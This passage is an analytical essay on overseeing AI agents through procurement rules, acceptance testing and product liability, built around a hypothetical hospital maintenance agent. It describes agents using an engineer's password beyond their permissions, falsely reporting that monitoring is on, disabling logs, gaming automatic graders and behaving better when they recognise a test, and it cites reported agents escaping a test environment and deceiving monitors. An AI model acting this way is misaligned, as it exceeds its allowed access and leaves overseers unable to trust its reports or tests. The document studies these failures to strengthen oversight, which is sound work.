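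An AI model labelled the behaviours from transcripts. It had to support each label with a quotation, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced the labels. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the same behaviours explained less of the difference. The evidence that teams check less is therefore stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much harm this does.

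A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) that examined the eight modules one at a time could pass every one, because the missing check belonged to the whole program and no one was responsible for it. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first, then make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file.

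In a hospital, agents may also work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated, among other settings, a fully booked clinic where urgent patients needed appointments that morning. To fit one in, an agent had to rebook a routine patient. Either one agent handled every caller, or each caller had a separate agent. When details of a patient's condition arrived over several calls, a single agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 93% of the time and separate agents 57%. When each caller gave all the details at once, the figures were 97% and 93%.

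Poor communication was only part of the explanation. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, in 80% of the cases where an urgent patient from the several-call group missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Often the agents offered a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. Success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. So separate agents don't have to do worse than a single agent, but someone has to notice which rule is missing. An analyst using STPA might find the missing rule by asking when failing to move a routine appointment would be dangerous.

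The clearest case of harm without a faulty part comes from an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). Nine agents each had to send a job to one of two services. The first had room for six jobs and the second for two, so the group could complete eight. The agents had identical instructions, couldn't see each other's choices, and learned that the first service had recently completed a job. If all nine made the sensible choice and used the first service, they completed six jobs and left the second service idle. If each had instead picked the first service with a probability of 0.81, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. Testing any one of these agents alone would show it making a reasonable choice, and replacing it with another copy of the same model would change nothing.

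## Buying AI: vendor questionnaires, contract terms and acceptance tests

Engineers can draw a system's control loop only if they know how the system works, and buyers often don't. A buyer has the documents the vendor sends, the results of its own trials, and whatever the contract lets it demand later. Most buying procedures treat AI as a product. The buyer describes what it needs, checks that the product fits the description, and holds the seller to that description.

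The US government publishes its procedure for buying AI in unusual detail. The main rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office that oversees how federal agencies spend money. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB, 2025), also known as M-25-22, covers a purchase from the first request to the end of the contract. These rules don't bind an ordinary hospital, but suppose the hospital follows them when it buys its maintenance agent from vendor B.

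### Specifying the purchase

OMB tells agencies to start by assembling a team with expertise in areas such as IT, privacy, law and budgeting. The team lists possible risks and judges whether the system is likely to be "high-impact", meaning its output would be the main basis for decisions or actions that seriously affect, for example, people's rights, safety or access to services. High-impact systems need extra safeguards, which according to National Law Review include adequate human oversight and a duty to pause any system that doesn't meet the minimum requirements.

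This sorting depends on what a system affects, not on how much it does by itself. A program that recommends which patients to treat first would probably count as high-impact, but an agent that rewrites the appointment software might look like routine IT, even though it works with much less supervision.

OMB also encourages agencies to specify the results they want and leave the method to the vendor. The hospital might ask for urgent security updates by the following Monday and no more than one failed update a month. This approach is sensible for a buyer that doesn't know how the product works, but an agent that used an engineer's password to finish on time would meet the specification. OMB does encourage agencies to make vendors correct "behavior defined as unacceptable", but someone at the hospital would have to think of stolen passwords and include them in the definition. The fault-tree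 experiments suggest that people rarely notice when such a list is incomplete.

Some agents may never reach the team. M-25-22 exempts common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors, unless the agency is buying them mainly for the AI. If a software company adds an agent to an office program the hospital already uses, it may not occur to anyone to treat this as a purchase of AI.

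### What the vendor hands over

Next, the buyer asks the vendor for documents. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, lists what agencies must request when they buy a large language model:

- the developer's policy on acceptable uses
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
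- a way for users to report bad outputs

An agency that wants more can ask about the model's standing instructions, its content filters and its scores for bias, honesty or accuracy.

M-26-04 carries out a presidential order against ideological bias and calls for models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments in a model's outputs. That wording doesn't cover anything a model learned by accident. Vendor A didn't intentionally encode its model's aim of satisfying an automatic grader, so the vendor could answer every question truthfully without mentioning that aim.

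The hospital's false monitoring report fits the rules better. OMB requires models to be truthful when a user asks for factual information, as an engineer does when asking whether logging is on. But the honesty scores that OMB suggests requesting measure how a model handles ambiguous and straightforward questions, not whether an agent truthfully reports what it has done. The reporting channel has a similar weakness, because an engineer can only report a false answer after discovering that it is false.

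Most of this information also has to pass from vendor A through vendor B. OMB acknowledges that when an agency buys through an intermediary, what it can learn depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate. The card will then describe the model, not the agent the hospital is buying. Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

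The UK government's standard questions for bidders, published in 2025 as procurement notice PPN 017, are more basic. They cover whether a bidder used AI to write its tender and whether AI is part of the service on offer. The hospital would learn nothing about how the agent behaves from a truthful "yes" to both.

### What 300 clean trials prove

The hospital's own acceptance test, a fixed set of trials that a system must pass before the buyer takes delivery, ought to be better evidence than anything the vendor writes. For example, the hospital might have the agent make 300 repairs on a copy of its software and see no unauthorised action.

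If the agent misbehaves with probability p on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. If the agent does 200 tasks a week, the hospital has evidence against an average of more than two unauthorised actions a week, but not against one. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 tasks would require 30,000 clean trials.

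The bound also depends on the trials being independent. If the hospital runs 30 different repairs ten times each, and the agent does the same thing every time it sees the same repair, the hospital has only 30 independent trials, not 300, and the bound rises to about 10%.

A bigger problem is that the bound applies only to work that resembles the tests. Let q be the share of real work that doesn't. The tests can't rule out failure on every one of those tasks, so the bound becomes:

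(1 − q) × 3/n + q

The access workaround can happen only when the agent has an urgent deadline, has been refused permission and can get hold of a password. If 2% of the agent's real work combines all three and none of the trials do, 300 trials without a workaround give an upper bound of about 3% on how often it happens in real work.

| Share of real work unlike the tests (q) | Bound after 300 clean trials | Bound after 3,000 clean trials |
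| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 20.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bound never falls below q, however many trials the hospital runs. Ten times as much testing lowers the bound a great deal in the first row but hardly at all in the third, so a buyer with a fixed budget may gain more from making its trials more realistic than from running more of them.

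The trials must also be able to reveal failures. If each failure has a probability d of being detected, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials is 3/(n × d) for work that resembles the tests. If d is one half, 300 clean trials give an upper bound of 2% instead of 1%. If the agent tailors its work to the grader and the hospital relies on automatic tests, d could be close to zero.

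OMB's rules address part of this. Under M-25-22, agencies must run independent evaluations on data they define. The vendor shouldn't have access to the data, which should be "as similar as possible" to what the system will encounter in use. M-25-21, OMB's companion memorandum on using AI, recommends testing in real-world conditions. It also warns agencies about overfitting, where a model scores well because its developer trained it on the test data. Keeping the data secret prevents this, but a model could still detect that a new task looks like a test. Making the data realistic should make that harder.

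### Recognising a test and acting on it

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets, including chats and agents' work, and asked models how likely each one was to come from a test. A model's score was the chance that it gave a randomly chosen test a higher estimate than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1.

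Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 0.83 at spotting tests, and a group of people scored 0.92. Both were better at spotting tests in agents' transcripts than in chats, which is a concern for anyone buying an agent. The models date from early 2025, so current models can probably do better.

However, the researchers asked the models directly whether they were being tested, and a model that can answer that question may never raise it unprompted. Even if a model recognises every test, the hospital's 1% bound fails only if the model behaves differently as a result.

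Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found signs of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from its user. Across 26 sets of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be facing a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this recognition made covert actions rarer, and they couldn't rule out that it explained some of the improvement. A buyer who saw only the 0.4% figure couldn't tell how much of the improvement to expect in use.

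Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that seemed to represent this recognition, it misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Such interventions can disturb a model in other ways, so the increase doesn't measure how the model would behave with real customers. The 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo Research saw early versions of the model mention being tested so often that Apollo thought further tests of the usual kind would yield little evidence about the model's alignment.

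OMB has agencies request system cards, among other documents, so a buyer may receive a warning of this kind without specifically asking for it. Someone would then have to realise that the warning also applies to the buyer's own acceptance test.

If a model recognises every test and behaves well whenever it does, q is effectively 1 and a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate. The hospital can still learn something if the agent sometimes mistakes a trial for real work. If it does so in one trial in ten, each trial has only a tenth of the chance of revealing misconduct, and 300 clean trials limit the failure rate to about 10%. If it does so in only one trial in 100, 300 clean trials put no limit on the failure rate.

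### A car that recognised its test

Regulators have dealt before with a product that passed its tests but performed worse in use. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the exhaust of two Volkswagen diesels and a BMW on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the other up to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The BMW stayed within the limit on most routes.

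For more than a year after the researchers published their report in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. In September 2015, it admitted that its software could detect a laboratory test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The emission controls worked fully during the test and much less on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Constancy, the claim that a system behaves the same in use as under test, was false for these cars. Traceability held, because engineers had designed the difference and the company could answer for it. US law also had a name for the software, a "defeat device". Product regulation therefore lacked only a test that would reveal the problem.

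The cars were easy to regulate because someone had designed them to behave differently in tests. An AI model can learn in training to behave better when it recognises a test, without anyone designing it to, so an inspector searching vendor A's code for a defeat device would find none.

The road measurement compared emissions in the laboratory with emissions on the road, so it would have revealed the difference just as well if the cause had been an accident. It also sampled the exhaust directly instead of relying on the car's computer. For the hospital, the equivalents are testing repairs on real patient records and keeping logs on a server that the agent can't reach.

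If the agent fails while being tested in real use, the failure affects real patients, so the hospital could have engineers approve every change for the first month and fewer changes after that. But the agent might also be able to recognise a month of close supervision, so the hospital would need to keep checking some of its work at unpredictable times for as long as it uses the agent.

### Terms that let a buyer look

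A buyer can check a system already in use only if the contract allows it. M-25-22 says contracts must let agencies evaluate a system regularly, for instance every quarter, and require vendors to provide the access and time needed. Contracts also can't prohibit an agency from sharing internally how the vendor tests its product.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for other agencies, proposed going further in March 2026. Its draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would let the government run its own undisclosed tests "at any time" on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". Realistic tests on the working system would give a model fewer clues that it was being tested than a separate test environment would, although an automated set of questions could still look artificial.

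GSA's draft would also have required any system that used "agentic processes" to summarise its intermediate actions and decision points, and to give people a way to intervene. For the hospital, an accurate summary would reveal that the agent had used an engineer's password. But the AI system would have written the summary itself, and an agent that falsely reports that monitoring is on could also leave out the password. Logs from separate software would be stronger evidence.

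| Subject | M-25-22 (April 2025) | M-26-04 (December 2025) | GSA's first draft clause (March 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | No specific question; agencies may define "unacceptable" behaviour | No question | Summaries of "agentic processes"; a means of human intervention |
| Unintended goals | No question | Covers only what developers "intentionally encode" | Covers only what contractors "intentionally encode" |
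| Misreporting | No question | Model must be "truthful" | System must be "truthful" |
| Behaviour under test | Secret, realistic test data | No question | Government tests of the "production AI system" |

GSA published a second draft in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it gave separate duties to the firms that develop a model, run it, adapt it for a particular use and deliver the finished service. Vendor A would have had duties as the developer, and vendor B as the firm that adapts the model and sells the agent.

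GSA dropped those roles from the final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that duties now pass to subcontractors only if they handle government data. An executive at the chip company Nvidia had argued for this, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That makes sense for protecting privacy, but an unintended objective comes from training. If vendor B ran vendor A's model on its own machines, vendor A might never touch the hospital's data and so might have no duties under such a clause. Vendor B would still be responsible to the hospital for a fault that it didn't cause and might not be able to find.

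In other respects, the final clause suits agents better than OMB's memoranda do. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause names "agentic system" and AI-enabled document tools among the products it covers. The government may test models for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and other factors, and may suspend them at any time. The contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately, so one false monitoring report wouldn't necessarily break the contract.

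According to Will, the contractor also has seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". This requirement is the closest the clause comes to making the contractor disclose how a model tends to act, but it covers only changes. If an agent was already willing to take passwords when it was delivered, the contractor would have nothing to report.

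The EU's model clauses for public buyers, which a group of buyers updated in 2025 with the European Commission's support, follow the structure of the AI Act. For high-risk systems, the clauses require risk management, automatic logs, human oversight and audit rights. The supplier must consider risks from both the system's intended purpose and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". An agent that takes a password during an ordinary repair is serving its intended purpose, and nobody has misused it. A supplier who knew that agents do this would have to list the risk, but one who looked mainly for misuse by people could miss it. The logs and audit rights would help whether or not the supplier listed the risk, because a buyer can use them without predicting the failure.

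### Incident reports and inspection

Duties to report incidents also carry over from ordinary products. They are especially useful for rare failures because they combine reports from many customers. If an agent exceeds its permissions once in 3,000 tasks, a hospital that gives it 300 tasks will probably see no cases. A hundred such hospitals would see about ten, and vendor B could warn them all after the first report.

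However, the reports cover only what the contract counts as an incident. GSA's first draft gave contractors 72 hours to report a confirmed or suspected incident, but took its definition from federal information-security law. Using someone else's password would probably meet that definition. A repair that passes its tests and then fails on real records might count only as an ordinary bug, even if thousands of similar bugs came from one objective the model had learned. The hospital's contract would need to define as incidents any unauthorised actions, false reports and repeated gaps between results in tests and in use.

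Vendors often resist inspection to protect trade secrets. The June draft clause exempted contractors from handing over source code or model weights, and M-26-04 advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as weights where possible. The hospital loses little from either provision, because it couldn't determine a model's objective from its weights. It would gain more from the right to see complete logs of the agent's sessions and the transcripts behind vendor A's test scores. The model's output in those transcripts might include a statement that it is in a test. GSA's first draft required contractors to preserve logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, which would help only if someone noticed the incident in time.

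### After delivery

Singapore's guidance focuses on the agent itself. The government launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, introducing technical controls, and helping users take responsibility. Computer Weekly reports that the framework addresses unauthorised actions and automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too readily.

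Singapore's list therefore includes the access workaround from the beginning. A hospital that limited the agent's access in advance would have a reason to search for stray passwords before the agent found one. An engineer alert to automation bias could also be less willing to trust the agent's report that monitoring is on. Limiting access would do less to stop an agent from writing repairs just to pass the tests, because it can do that without exceeding its permissions.

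Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework is voluntary and applies to organisations that use agents, including agents from other companies. Those organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The hospital would therefore be clearly responsible for its risks, but it would still need vendor A's cooperation to learn how the model was trained.

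An agency would also need staff to oversee its AI systems. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency in that position may already understand that its AI systems can act in ways nobody approved. Changing how it thinks about AI wouldn't give it the staff to read the logs.

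M-25-22 recommends that agencies decide in advance what would make them stop using a system, such as higher costs or worse performance. The most useful measure for the hospital might be the gap between the agent's results in tests and in use. Suppose the model passes 94% of test repairs, but only 70% of its repairs still work after a month with real patient records. The model might be tailoring its repairs to the grader, or the tests might be too easy. The hospital could refuse to renew the contract without knowing which.

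## Product liability: what counts as a defect and who pays

A contract can settle what vendor B owes the hospital, but it does little for the hospital's patients, who didn't sign it and probably don't know that an agent maintains their records. A patient injured by the agent's work can turn to product liability law, which makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products. Treating the agent as a product has legal consequences here. The court asks whether the product had a defect, and usually doesn't need to know what anyone intended.

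### From injury to compensation

Suppose one of the agent's repairs passes the hospital's automatic tests but drops the allergy warnings from some real patient records. A doctor sees no warning and prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction. A claim against the vendors has five steps:

1. The patient shows that a product caused the harm, not a service or a piece of information.
2. The patient shows that the product had a defect.
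3. The patient shows damage of a kind that the law compensates.
4. The patient shows that the defect caused the damage.
5. The vendors raise any defences, such as misuse of the product or a fault that nobody could have discovered.

A product liability claim starts only after someone has been hurt, and if it succeeds, it ends in a payment. It improves the product only indirectly, if the maker would rather fix the design than keep paying compensation.

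Product liability claims over software often failed at the outset because many judges thought of products as physical goods. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal court in Florida let most of her claims go ahead in May 2025. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, the court treated the app as a product for claims about alleged defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within the app. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", according to the order quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

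The distinction between design and expression could matter for the hospital's false monitoring report. The report is a sentence, so vendor A might argue that it is expression. A patient would do better to challenge a design that lets an agent switch off its own logging.

At the fourth step, the product frame has an unexpected advantage. If a hospital employee deliberately misused a password, a court might decide that the employee's free choice caused the harm, rather than the maker of the login system. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so the court treats its choice as something the product did, and the agent's maker can't shift the blame to it in the same way.

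### Three kinds of defect and two tests

Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* lists the three kinds of defect that US law recognises: faulty manufacture, faulty design and inadequate warning. A car with one badly welded brake line has a manufacturing defect, because it departs from the maker's own plans. If the plans put the brake line next to the exhaust, every car has a design defect. If the brakes fade on long descents and the manual doesn't mention it, the warning is inadequate.

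An objective that a model picked up by accident could count as either a manufacturing defect or a design defect. A patient's lawyer might call it a manufacturing defect, since vendor A planned a model that writes working code and training produced something else. That would be a powerful argument, because a maker is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was. Vendor A would reply that every copy of the model is identical, and that a statement of what a company hoped to build isn't a design. Courts are used to comparing a faulty unit with sound ones, so they would probably treat the objective as a design defect.

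Courts have two main tests for a defective design. One is the consumer-expectation test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. An AI agent that takes an engineer's password would fail this test today, but it could pass later if people hear of enough such cases to expect them. Some courts avoid the test for complicated products because ordinary users have no clear idea how safe these should be.

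The risk-utility test compares the cost of a safer design with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand wrote the idea as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Applied to a product, it becomes:

The design is defective if B < H × r

B is the cost of the safer design, H is the expected harm without it, and r is the share of that harm the safer design would prevent.

Suppose the hospital's agent does 10,000 tasks a year and uses someone else's password in one task out of 2,000, or five times a year. One in 50 of these workarounds injures a patient, and the average injury costs $300,000. The expected harm is 5 × 0.02 × $300,000, or $30,000 a year.

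| Safer design | Yearly cost | Share of harm prevented | Harm prevented per year | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block logins with passwords that nobody issued to the agent | $8,000 | 90% | $27,000 | Leaving it out is a defect |
| Have an engineer approve every change | $150,000 | 95% | $28,500 | Not required |
| Train the model not to take passwords | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No comparison possible |

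If only one in five injured patients wins compensation, blocking the passwords saves vendor B $5,400 a year in payments, which is less than blocking them costs. A vendor that considers only its own costs would therefore not block them. Liability gives vendors the right incentive only if victims can find out what happened. An agent that conceals its actions makes a successful claim less likely, so its vendor has less incentive to fix it than to fix an agent whose mistakes are easy to see.

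### When nobody can train the tendency out

In many US states, a claimant has to describe a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the maker could have sold instead. The alternative can be a change to the software around the model. For the access workaround, the patient only has to describe a version that blocks the login, and doesn't need to know how to change the model's tendencies.

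The allergy case is harder, because no lock or filter would make the model write working code. The patient's expert might propose a grader that used hidden tests on realistic records. But to show that this would have prevented the injury, the expert would have to retrain the model, which only vendor A has the data and computers to do. Vendor A could point out that a model might learn to satisfy the new grader too. If nobody knows a training method that works, the patient has no alternative to describe, and vendor A may win.

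A plaintiff could show that a safer product was possible by pointing to a competitor's model that does the same repairs and rarely tailors its work to the grader. This comparison won't work if every developer has the same problem. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the lawsuit by saying every major AI lab had identified the challenge at issue. A developer could use the same point in a design-defect case to argue that no safer design existed. That argument wouldn't be conclusive, because US courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless.

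Some courts have required claimants to prove less. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once a claimant shows that a design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under this rule, Vendor A, which has the training records, would have to explain them. In a 1983 case about a shallow swimming pool with a slippery vinyl floor, New Jersey's highest court went further and held that a jury could find a product too dangerous to sell even if nobody could make a safer one. The state's legislature restricted that rule four years later. Applied to AI, the court's rule would make not knowing how to remove a dangerous tendency a reason to keep a model off the market, at least for some uses. It is debatable whether a judge should make that decision for a technology with so many uses, and most judges have been reluctant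 to make such decisions.

### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes several of these obstacles. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Its definition of a product includes software, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and developers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

A directive doesn't bind companies directly. Each member state must pass its own law by 9 December 2026, and an injured person sues under that law. If a country is late, its courts must interpret the older national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law. A product already on the market stays under the old rules from 1985, unless an update changes it so much that it counts as a new product. A patient's rights could depend on the country and on the model's release date.

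Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to describe an alternative design. The words "entitled to" make this test stricter than one based on what users do expect, because people can grow used to a danger and still have a right to something safer. Vendor A can't escape liability by mentioning the problem in a model card. According to the directive's recitals (its introductory notes), a maker can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

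One factor in Article 7 is a product's ability to keep learning after its release. This may not help much here, since vendor A's model learned to satisfy its grader before anyone bought it and its weights haven't changed since. Under Recital 32, which is broader, a company that builds a product that can come to act in ways nobody predicted should still be liable for any harm this does. Recitals guide judges without binding them, but the general test in Article 7 would probably lead to the same result, because most people would think a patient is entitled to expect allergy warnings to still work after a software repair.

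None of this depends on whether the agent had a goal or on what vendor A intended. That is good evidence against the strong claim that the product frame can't deal with agentic failures. The directive provides for products that behave unexpectedly, and it makes the manufacturer responsible for them without requiring a decision on whether such a product is an agent.

Proof is easier too. Once the patient has made a plausible case, Article 9 lets the court order the vendors to disclose relevant evidence, such as session logs and training records. If they don't, the court must presume a defect under Article 10. If the case is still too complex to prove after disclosure, the patient need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the injury. The recitals give the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity. The vendors can try to rebut any of these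 presumptions.

Deception weakens one part of this arrangement, the duty to disclose, which covers only evidence that a defendant has. An agent that switched off its logging left none. The court could still presume a defect if the product lacked legally required logging, but the law may not require logging for an ordinary maintenance agent. Even if it does, vendor B could argue that it supplied the logging and the agent turned it off. I expect a court would be reluctant to accept that argument, though the wording of the law does not rule it out.

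A patient can also choose whom to sue, because vendor A and vendor B can each be liable for the whole loss. Vendor A avoids liability only if it proves that the fault lay in vendor B's design or instructions, and in that case vendor B still has to pay. Gaps in responsibility are therefore less of a problem here than under the US government's purchasing clause, where a developer that never handles the customer's data may have no duties.

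The most important defence, in Article 11, covers development risks. A vendor isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The vendor's own knowledge is irrelevant, so ignoring research or skipping tests doesn't help its defence. The relevant period continues for as long as the vendor can still update the product.

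For the access workaround this defence looks weak, because published incidents have made the danger well known. The defence gets stronger as a model gets better at hiding a tendency. It is strongest when the model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, since vendor A could then argue that no existing test would have revealed the fault. The outcome depends largely on whether "defect" means the particular fault or the general danger. In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defence to a bottler after a mineral water bottle exploded because of a hairline crack. The bottler knew that bottles could have such cracks, even if it couldn't have found that one. On that reasoning, a developer that knows models can behave differently under test couldn't rely on the defence because it missed this in one model.

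Member states may also withhold the defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the old rules, and the directive lets states keep existing measures of this kind if they notify the European Commission by 9 December.

### Harm that leads to no claim

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use for work. If the agent corrupts the hospital's records, the hospital has to rely on its contract with vendor B. If the agent exposes patients' records, data-protection law applies instead.

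The directive also excludes purely financial losses, so a customer whose AI agent empties their bank account has no claim under it, however defective the agent was. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give their login details to an AI agent would bear any losses themselves, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). US courts also generally leave purely financial losses to contract law.

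Near misses are a larger gap for oversight. In the example above, the agent uses someone else's password five times a year and injures a patient about once in ten years. About 49 out of 50 workarounds therefore lead to no claim, although each is evidence of the same tendency. The hospital may have had ten years of warnings before a court hears the first case.

Sometimes nobody can identify the victims of a harm. Suppose a failed repair stops appointment reminders for 10,000 patients. Normally 97 of them would develop complications that year, but 100 do because of missed appointments. The repair has harmed three people, yet each of the 100 can show only a 3% chance of being one of them. US courts usually require a chance above 50%, so all 100 claims would fail. Article 10 of the directive wouldn't help, because a 3% chance doesn't make the repair a likely cause of any one patient's complications.

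If someone discovers a dangerous tendency in an AI system before it hurts anyone, usually nobody can claim damages. Regulators can still order a recall, and newer safety statutes that name loss of control or deception can apply before anyone is hurt.

Testing inside an AI company creates another gap. Under Article 11, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it neither sold the product nor put it into service. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, warns that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies run harmful experiments. The gap is partial, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that makes a product for its own use. Commercial use of an in-house model in Europe might therefore count as putting it into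 service, though a test in California wouldn't.

### What the lawsuits blame

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. Their case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, includes claims for defective design and inadequate warnings. They allege that OpenAI cut safety testing short and designed ChatGPT to keep people engaged by remembering earlier conversations and behaving in an agreeable, human-like way. OpenAI denies responsibility. As in *Garcia*, the alleged defect is a design the company chose, and the harm came through conversation.

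On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Most of the examples concern violence, suicide, bad medical advice and children's data, but the states also describe agents that hacked other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). Iowa's suit includes a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

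The states also treat sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering and agreeing with users, as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate people. But a model can learn that habit by accident if its training rewards answers that people like, as the shop's customer-service agent did. Calling it a company strategy fits the traceability claim that every harm leads back to someone's decision. The lawyers may simply believe that OpenAI knew and did nothing, and they also have a reason to stress deception because they are suing under consumer-protection laws.

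California's suit of 16 November comes closest to alleging misaligned conduct. It concerns an incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI's models disobey instructions, cheat, attack other companies' systems, and "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", as Boone quotes the complaint. These allegations cover agentic and deceptive failures, and perhaps goal-directed ones. But the state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It seeks court orders, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the competition law.

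Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had already sued over the same incident in September. The suit relies on California's computer-access law and seeks an injunction instead of money. OpenAI calls it "completely without merit".

None of the reported claims treats an agent's unauthorised action as a product defect. Three facts would each make a defect claim difficult: the experimental models were still in testing, the immediate victim was a company, and the reports describe no physical injury. The states chose laws that don't require an injured customer, which suggests that the claims didn't allege a defect because of the limits of product liability, more than because of how anyone understood AI.

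Some politicians want to change those limits. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it". He wants AI developers to face product-liability standards (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, 2026). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Such a law might cover the hospital's access workaround, since the agent logged in with a password it wasn't authorized to use, but it would not address repairs that merely pass their tests. The White House and much of Hawley's party oppose new regulation of this sort (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*,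 2026).

The European Parliament is also divided over whether AI needs separate liability rules, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. In an October 2026 debate, the Green member Kim van Sparrentak called for a liability act that covers testing and development, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

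### Liability without a defect

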